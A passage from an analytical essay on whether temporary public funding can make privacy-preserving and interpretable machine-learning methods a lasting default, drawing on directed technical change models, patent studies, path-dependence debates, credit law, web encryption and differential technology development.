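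The longer the economy waits to switch, the more output it loses by switching. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the economy in this example needs three years after the switch to reach the output it would have reached in one without switching. If clean machines start out only a quarter as good as dirty ones, it needs five.

A temporary subsidy can permanently redirect research if ε is above 1. Acemoglu and colleagues also wanted dirty production to stop growing, which takes closer substitutes (an ε of at least 1.5 in this example). With weaker substitutes, clean technology attracts all the research, but dirty production keeps growing along with the economy. A funder who only wants a private method to be the usual choice needs the permanent shift in research, while one who wants fewer people exposed to unprotected systems needs something closer to stopping the growth of those systems.

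The model assumes that a large enough subsidy attracts every scientist, so the dirty technology stops improving. This fits machine learning badly, because no public funder could stop ordinary methods from improving. Suppose a private method starts at half the quality of the ordinary one and improves by 10 percent a year. It would catch up in eight years if the ordinary method stopped improving, but would take 38 if the ordinary method improved by 8 percent a year.

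The other assumption is that each technology builds mainly on its own past. That is reasonable for energy, since a better coal plant doesn't improve a solar panel. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their results still hold with some spillover between the two. But a subsidy changes the ratio A_c/A_d only if the advances it funds help one technology more than the other, and private and ordinary training have far more in common than coal and solar power do.

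### Car makers and the price of fuel

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) found that firms in the car industry patented more clean inventions (for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars) and fewer dirty ones (for combustion engines) when they faced higher fuel prices. Firms also tended to continue in the direction of their earlier research.

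In a working paper of the same title, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) give detailed estimates for 3,423 companies and individual inventors. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which screens out most trivial ones. Fuel taxes vary between countries and firms sell in different places, so the researchers could compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year. A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Another statistical method gave a smaller effect on clean patents that could have been due to chance, so the estimated increase in clean patents is uncertain.

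Government research subsidies for clean car technology had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with more patents for fuel-efficient combustion engines, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. This is discouraging for a funder who hopes grants will move an industry to a radically different method.

These estimates show limited path dependence. A firm with 10 percent more accumulated clean patents produced about 3 percent more new ones, and a 10 percent larger stock among other firms in the places where its inventors worked added another 2.7 percent. So if a temporary programme raised every firm's stock of clean patents by 10 percent, new clean patents would rise by less than 6 percent, which isn't enough to replace the extra stock as it ages. If patents lose a fifth of their value each year, as the paper assumes, and the industry is otherwise steady,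 about half of the extra stock would be gone after eight years. That is slower than the fading Myers measured for NIH grants.

The working paper's simulations also depend on a lasting change. With fuel prices permanently 40 percent higher from 2006, the stock of clean patents caught up with the dirty stock in 2020. At 2005 prices, it took until well after 2030. Without path dependence in the model, the price rise was much less effective. The simulations therefore show past research amplifying the effect of a permanent incentive, but they don't show that it could replace one.

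### Are private and interpretable models close substitutes?

No well-known study has estimated ε for private and ordinary models, so this has to be a rough judgement for each method.

Secure hardware is an almost perfect substitute for an ordinary server because it leaves the model unchanged, so a small change in cost or in customers' demands could move many users from one to the other. But nearly all progress in models and chips helps both kinds of server, so it would be hard to give secure hardware a lead with a temporary subsidy.

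A language model trained with differential privacy can replace an ordinary one for some jobs, such as correcting grammar, but not for answering questions about rare facts. Private fine-tuning is closer to a complement to general models, because the better the model a hospital starts with, the more it can do with a version tuned privately on its records. In Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model, a temporary subsidy doesn't change the long-run direction of research when two technologies are complements. Private fine-tuning might well last, but it would do so because hospitals have a use for it rather than because it was once subsidized.

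Short rule lists for tabular data are the best candidate for a default that lasts after funding stops. They do the same job as a black box with similar accuracy, and better algorithms for finding rules do little to improve neural networks. But there is often little accuracy left to gain on such data, so even a well-funded lead has little room to grow, and sellers still prefer models they can charge for.

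After-the-fact explanations and mechanistic interpretability are complements to black boxes, because people who use more black boxes have more to explain. These methods could become standard without displacing the black boxes that Rudin objects to.

### Could anyone have chosen a different path?

Some sceptics think that people who try to set a lasting default overestimate what foresight can achieve. Ben Garfinkel, who leads the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* that someone who had foreseen the importance of agriculture, the printing press or electricity would still have had trouble changing its long-run effects.

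In a 2019 online discussion prompted by the talk, participants could think of few choices in AI research that a small group could have changed and that would have mattered for decades. One suggestion was the field's use of Python, which lets through some errors that a stricter language such as OCaml would catch. But even with hindsight, it was hard to say how anyone could have moved the field to OCaml, or to argue that the choice mattered much. Another participant thought something like deep learning was probably inevitable, but that AI safety research could easily have gone another way because it got so little clear feedback about which ideas were right. If that is correct, interpretability should be easier to steer than privacy, because mathematicians can prove a privacy guarantee, while researchers still disagree about what counts as a good explanation.

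Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind gives a reason for Garfinkel's doubt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he responded to the common saying that technology only opens a door and we decide whether to walk through it by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can refuse a useful technology for a while, but a rival that adopts it gains resources and eventually puts pressure on everyone else. His main example is Japan, whose rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries, though historians dispute how completely the country gave them up. American steamships then arrived in 1853 and showed how far behind Japan had fallen. Dafoe also mentions Britain's local electricity systems, which suited its politics until they became too expensive compared with a national grid.

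Dafoe thinks claims of path dependence in technology are "probably overstated", because the winning path was often the more viable one. In his own field, safety-minded researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. He suggests that without them, companies might still have developed it two years later, because an assistant that ignores its users is a bad product. Funding for privacy could likewise bring a method forward by two years without changing what the industry eventually adopts.

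Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, took the most extreme position in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. It points out that separate inventors and isolated civilisations have repeatedly arrived at the same technologies, and concludes that people discover an existing path of development and have little power to choose another. The company has an obvious interest in concluding that nobody can stop automation, but the historical pattern is still real.

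The pattern is about broad inventions, however. Societies that invented writing independently ended up with different scripts and kept them for centuries. Similarly, even if people were certain to build language models, they could still build them with or without protection for the people in the training data. This fits Clancy's view that path dependence is strong but bounded.

The competitive pressure to drop a method is also only as strong as the disadvantage the method creates. A company can more easily survive losing a few percent of its computing capacity to secure hardware than having a model that is five years out of date. Governments can remove the advantage of dropping a protection by requiring it of every company in a market. Dafoe himself accepts that expertise and sunk investment give technologies momentum, and he considers early work on safety and interpretability a very good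 bet. He wants funders to look for work the market would not have done in time.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to forecasts in which AI spreads through society without meaningful opposition. He argues that people choose both whether to invent a technology and whether to adopt it. Institutions, public fears and organised resistance affect both choices. He is right that these choices make the future less predictable than Mechanize claims, but they don't make it easier for a funder to control. The officials who banned noise in census statistics were making such a choice.

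### What law, standards and platforms can hold in place

American credit law has supported a form of interpretability for about half a century. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary describes a way to find the reasons from a table of points. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average and reports the biggest shortfalls. If the average is 30 points for both length of credit history and income, and an applicant gets 10 for credit history and 25 for income, the lender lists credit history first.

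A black box has no such table, so a lender has to estimate the reasons with a tool such as SHAP. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the regulation, advised that lenders must give accurate reasons even when their models are complicated. It added that lenders who use after-the-fact explanations must be able to check them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form when it wasn't the real one.

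Advice like this is easy to reverse. New leadership at the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single announcement in May 2025. The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because it is in the statute and the regulation. But a lender that expects no enforcement has little motive to choose a more readable model. The law creates a lasting demand for reasons, and it doesn't require a particular kind of model, so a black box with an explanation tool can meet that demand as long as regulators and courts accept the explanations.

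Encryption on the web is a better example of a protective default that spread widely. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser were encrypted. That year a non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, began giving websites the necessary certificates for free, and in 2018 Chrome started to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". By 2020, about 95 percent of pages opened in Chrome were encrypted. A website owner who dropped encryption now would save almost nothing, and the warning would frighten visitors away.

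Encryption was cheap, didn't make websites worse, and had a standard that browsers and servers already shared. A private model may lack these advantages. Privately trained models don't have to work with one another the way browsers and servers do, so companies don't need to copy each other's choices to stay compatible. Secure hardware is more promising, because a phone needs an agreed way to check what a server is running. For differential privacy, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines in 2025 for evaluating a product's privacy claims. These can help buyers who want privacy avoid bad products, but other buyers can ignore them.

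Google could use Chrome to impose encryption because few of its customers lost anything, whereas advertisers depended on cookies. A platform owner can therefore sustain a default for years in place of a public subsidy, but this does not satisfy premise 5 because the default still needs the owner's support.

### When AI rewrites the code

AI may weaken every software default, including a privacy-preserving one, by making defaults easier to replace. Rewriting a large program in another language used to be so slow that companies kept old choices for decades. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, his program for running JavaScript, out of Zig, its original language.

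Suppose the shared tools and experience behind a default are worth 3 to a company and switching would cost it 4. The company gains by switching only if a rival method's other advantages are worth more than 7. If AI cuts the switching cost to 1, that threshold falls to 4, and it falls further if AI can also write the tools the rival lacks. A lower threshold helps a funder who wants companies to leave ordinary training, but it also makes it easier for them to go back once the grants end. The default then depends more on what adopters currently want and less on early events.

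The port of Bun is a favourable case, and its owner, Anthropic, sells AI that writes code. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and thousands of existing tests can catch mistakes. A company that moves to private training has no such guide, because the new model is supposed to behave differently and ordinary tests can miss a broken privacy guarantee. AI that writes code also doesn't replace chips or cover the cost of another training run. It probably reduces switching costs most for tools and interfaces, and least for methods that need new hardware or a new model.

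AI could also strengthen whatever is already dominant. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science gets stuck because researchers spend years mastering existing methods, and because referees and funding agencies find familiar work easier to approve. He suggests that AI could explore neglected alternatives or become a "Lock-In Amplifier". AI can shorten the time researchers need to learn a new method, but it can't by itself make grant committees more willing to fund unfamiliar work. It is also trained on a literature in which ordinary methods greatly outnumber privacy-preserving ones, so it will often suggest an ordinary method first.

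Even an AI that was equally good at both kinds of research could widen the gap between ordinary and private methods. Suppose the two start level, but all the research goes into ordinary methods. If ordinary methods improve by 10 percent a year, they are 61 percent ahead after five years. If AI doubles the pace to 20 percent, they are 149 percent ahead. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes it more expensive to bring researchers back.

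Automated research may affect privacy and interpretability differently. AI systems make the fastest progress on research problems when a program can score each attempt. Software can score private training by calculating ε and measuring accuracy, so an AI could try thousands of training recipes under a fixed privacy limit. There is no equally reliable way to score whether a person understands a model. Automated research could therefore make private training more efficient while leaving interpretability further behind the models it is meant to explain.

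## Whether funders can choose the right method early

In 1980 the British researcher David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone who tries to steer a technology. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on a technology's early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the growing difficulty to groups that form around a technology and want to keep it.

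A funder of privacy-preserving methods already knows the harm but not which remedy will work. In the 1980s Paul David called governments in this position "blind giants", because they have the most power over a contest between techniques at the start, when they know the least. *Path Dependence* notes that he thought a market might lock in one technique before anyone knew what each would eventually offer. He also worried about "angry orphans", the users left with a technique that everyone else has abandoned.

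### When to wait

Keeping options open helps only if useful information arrives soon enough. David therefore recommends comparing the expected value of waiting for more information with what people lose in the meantime.

In Arthur's model, suppose two privacy methods compete in the evenly split market described earlier, and a funder can pay for 15 adoptions. The funder thinks there is a 60 percent chance that method A protects people better than method B. If it backs A at once, A has an 86 percent chance of winning, so the better method wins with a probability of 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57 percent. If the funder waits until it knows which method is better, that method may have fallen behind. If it is 10 adopters behind, the 15 adoptions put it 5 ahead, and it wins 62 percent of the time. Waiting is slightly better in this case. It would be worse if the better method had fallen 15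 behind, because its chance of winning would then be only 50 percent. It would also be worse if the funder had been 80 percent sure of A at the start, because backing A at once would then give the better method a 71 percent chance.

Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, find that a very impatient policymaker should support the leading standard, while a very patient one should support the lagging standard. A plausible reason is that supporting the lagging standard delays lock-in, which gives people more time to find out which standard is better.

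Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he favoured technologies whose faults show quickly and cost little to fix. He distrusted long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure. A funder can often recognise these features without predicting a technology's effects. By this standard, software for private training is a safer choice than a special chip for homomorphic encryption. But companies can also abandon such software easily when the grants end, so a funder who follows Collingridge's advice gives up some of the permanence that premise 5 requires.

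Funders may not be able to choose the right method early even with expert advice. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Privacy and interpretability research are also small fields, so a funder who asks which method is best will often be asking someone who helped invent one of the options.

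### Hwang's list in hindsight

In June 2020 Hwang recommended three kinds of research to make machine learning less dependent on real-world data. Few-shot learning aims to teach a system a task from a handful of examples. In simulation learning, a system practises in a virtual world, for instance by picking up objects with a simulated robot arm. In self-play, a system competes against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from 30 million moves in human games, whereas its successor AlphaZero used none.

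Few-shot learning succeeded, but it came from a private company with plenty of data, the kind of company Hwang expected to neglect it. In May 2020 OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its paper on GPT-3. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the model could often do a task without further training. On one general-knowledge test, it scored 64 percent without examples and 71 percent with them. OpenAI had achieved this by training a very large model on about 300 billion tokens of text.

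This partly vindicates his choice. A hospital with 20 labelled examples can now do some tasks that used to take thousands. But someone has to train the general model first, which means much of the need for data has moved from the user to the developer. In 2020 many few-shot researchers were training models on large numbers of miniature tasks, hoping the models would learn how to learn. A funder who had backed that technique would have chosen a sensible goal but, at least for language, probably the wrong way to reach it.

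The kind of data also mattered. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages and books, which companies in democracies could obtain too, rather than on the citizen records that Hwang had worried about.

Simulation and self-play did well in narrower areas, as Hwang had expected. He had warned that a drone trained in a simulation without wind might fly badly outdoors. In 2023 a University of Zurich drone trained mainly in simulation won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its designers had used measurements from real flights to correct the simulator. DeepMind adapted methods from AlphaZero to search for faster algorithms and prove theorems, tasks in which a program can check the result. Neither approach has replaced the human text that language models start from. Hwang also correctly predicted that using these methods to save data would take more computing power.

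His choices among privacy methods had mixed results too. Federated learning became standard in Google's keyboard, while homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for language models. One list isn't enough to judge how well funders choose in general or what more money would have achieved. But it suggests that a goal, such as learning from few examples, may remain a good choice for longer than the technique that looks most promising at the time.

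### When a method spreads but misses its purpose

Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) argue in *You Still See Me* that a privacy method can do exactly what its designers promised, become popular and still leave people more closely watched. In their main example, Mastercard sold customer data to Google in 2018 so that Google could find out whether its online advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said encryption prevented each company from seeing information that identified the other's users.

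Two companies can compare customer lists in this way with private set intersection, which finds the entries they share without revealing the rest. In one version, each customer has a numerical code and each company has a secret number. A company raises the code to the power of its secret number, divides by a prime that both companies use, and keeps the remainder. Suppose the code is 2, the prime is 23 and the secret numbers are 3 and 5. The first company turns 2 into 8, and the second turns 8 into 16. In the other order, 2 becomes 9 and then 16. Both routes give 16, so the companies can find a match without showing each other the original code. (Real systems use enormously larger numbers.)

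Yew and colleagues object that the technique removes the security concerns and commercial caution that might once have kept companies from combining such data. Companies may also face less regulation, because privacy laws often impose fewer duties on data that no longer identify anyone. Protecting the training data also doesn't protect the people on whom a company later uses the model. A language model can infer that someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, even if it has never processed anything else from that person.

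Defenders of these techniques have a good reply. Yew and colleagues accept that the guarantees hold and blame data protection law for the problem. They also describe uses in the public interest. Employers in Boston, for example, have contributed encrypted wage data to a study of pay gaps by race and gender, knowing in advance what the study would calculate. Encryption is also clearly an improvement when two companies would otherwise have exchanged raw records.

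The effect on privacy therefore depends on what companies would have done without the technique. If the technique reduces exposure from each use of data by 90 percent, but companies then use data 20 times as often, total exposure doubles. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting systems with built-in limits. Yew and colleagues suggest software that permits only agreed calculations, or that makes data inaccessible after a set time.

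*A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* (van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often choose privacy thresholds by precedent, and that a formal score can make a questionable project look objective. It recommends focusing on harm to the people whose data a project uses. The paper is right that nobody can derive an acceptable ε from the mathematics alone. Google reported an ε of at most 2 for VaultGemma and accepted about 12 for a US English keyboard model, though the two figures apply to different units of data. But ε still has a practical meaning, because it limits what an attacker can learn.

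Van Daalen and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that attackers are unlikely to identify people by combining leaked data with outside sources. The Census Bureau reconstructed its 2010 records from published tables, which suggests that the risk is real. Formal guarantees are still useful against that kind of attack, but a funder also has to ask what people will do with the protected system. The same question applies to explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which became popular even though a company can use them to hide discrimination.

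### Ways to steer

A funder doesn't have to choose a single method. The alternatives require different knowledge and go wrong in different ways.

| Approach | What the funder must know in advance | What happens if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Back one method | Which method will work best and protect the right people | Better rivals lose staff and support, and adopters may get stuck |
| Fund several methods | Which methods are worth trying | Some money is lost, but a better method may survive |
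| Require an outcome by law | Which outcome matters, whether it is achievable and how to check it | A whole industry works toward a bad target until the law changes |
| Buy only systems with the property | How to specify the property and how much to pay for it | The buyer overpays, gets a worse system or receives no offers |
| Pay for shared tools and tests | What people need to build or measure | Nobody uses them, or researchers pursue misleading scores |
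| Speed up protective technologies | Which technologies reduce risk and whether funding can change their timing | The funding may speed up a harmful technology |

When funders don't know which method will succeed, it is sensible to fund several at the research stage. If five projects each have an independent 20 percent chance of success, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The chance is lower if they share a weakness, such as needing the same unavailable chip. Klinger and colleagues add that different sectors may need different methods, and that inventors often combine ideas from several traditions. They also argue that the market supplies too little diversity, because whoever maintains an alternative captures only part of the benefit. But they acknowledge that funders may lack the information, incentives or scale to correct this.

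Spreading the money across several methods works less well once methods compete for adopters. In the earlier illustration, when 55 percent of newcomers prefer the rival, a lead of 15 adoptions gives a method a 30 percent chance of winning. If the funder instead buys 5 adoptions for each of three methods in separate markets, each method has only a 4 percent chance. A portfolio protects the funder from a bad choice partly by giving up the large lead that the early-investment argument relies on.

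Laws that require an outcome can leave the choice of method to companies. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 percent within roughly five years, without requiring a particular device. The government later extended the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Inspectors could check compliance by measuring exhaust. Auditors can check a differential privacy guarantee by examining the proof and the code, but there is no comparable measure of whether people understand a model.

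A badly defined outcome lets companies comply without providing the protection lawmakers wanted. Van Daalen and colleagues point out that a company can follow European data protection rules and still violate people's privacy, for example by claiming a "legitimate interest" in their data and telling them about the collection. A more exact rule would close some gaps but require lawmakers to know more in advance.

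Buyers can also specify a result and let suppliers compete to achieve it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries from manufacturers that met a published specification. A health agency could similarly promise to buy a diagnostic model that reaches a given accuracy within a given privacy limit. Nobody would deliver if the limit were too strict, and the agency would pay for something companies would have sold anyway if it were too loose. Either mistake is easier to fix than one written into law, because the agency can change the next contract.

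Funding shared tests requires less foresight than backing a method, and the tests produce the information that David thought governments should pay for. For example, comparisons with simpler probes revealed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. But a neutral test doesn't give any particular method a lead. A cautious funder could begin with tests and several research projects, then use purchasing to support the methods that pass. By then the ordinary method may be further ahead, so the purchases would have to be larger.

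Differential technology development is a strategy for changing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in the early 2000s, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it as a principle for research policy in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, including safety features, defences against misuse and less risky substitutes.

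Suppose a new way of extracting personal data from models will appear in four years and a defence against it in six. Funding that brings the defence forward by two years prevents two years of exposure, even if someone would have invented the defence anyway. This benefit doesn't depend on lock-in, so Allan Dafoe, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, can support such funding while doubting many claims of path dependence.

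Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the approach works only if funders can anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, and they think both are sometimes possible. They also argue that funders can help after a harmful technology has spread, as governments have done by supporting low-emission energy. This partly answers Collingridge, because a funder who waits until the harm is visible can still pay for a substitute, although replacing an established technology will be slow.

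Critics doubt that funders can separate protective research from risky research. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in 2023 that practical work on making AI systems behave well also makes them more attractive to customers and investors, so it may speed up the development it is supposed to make safer. Private set intersection similarly protects customer lists while making new tracking possible. People also disagree about which technologies are protective. A police force may see face recognition as a defence against crime, while people under surveillance may want funding for ways to defeat it.
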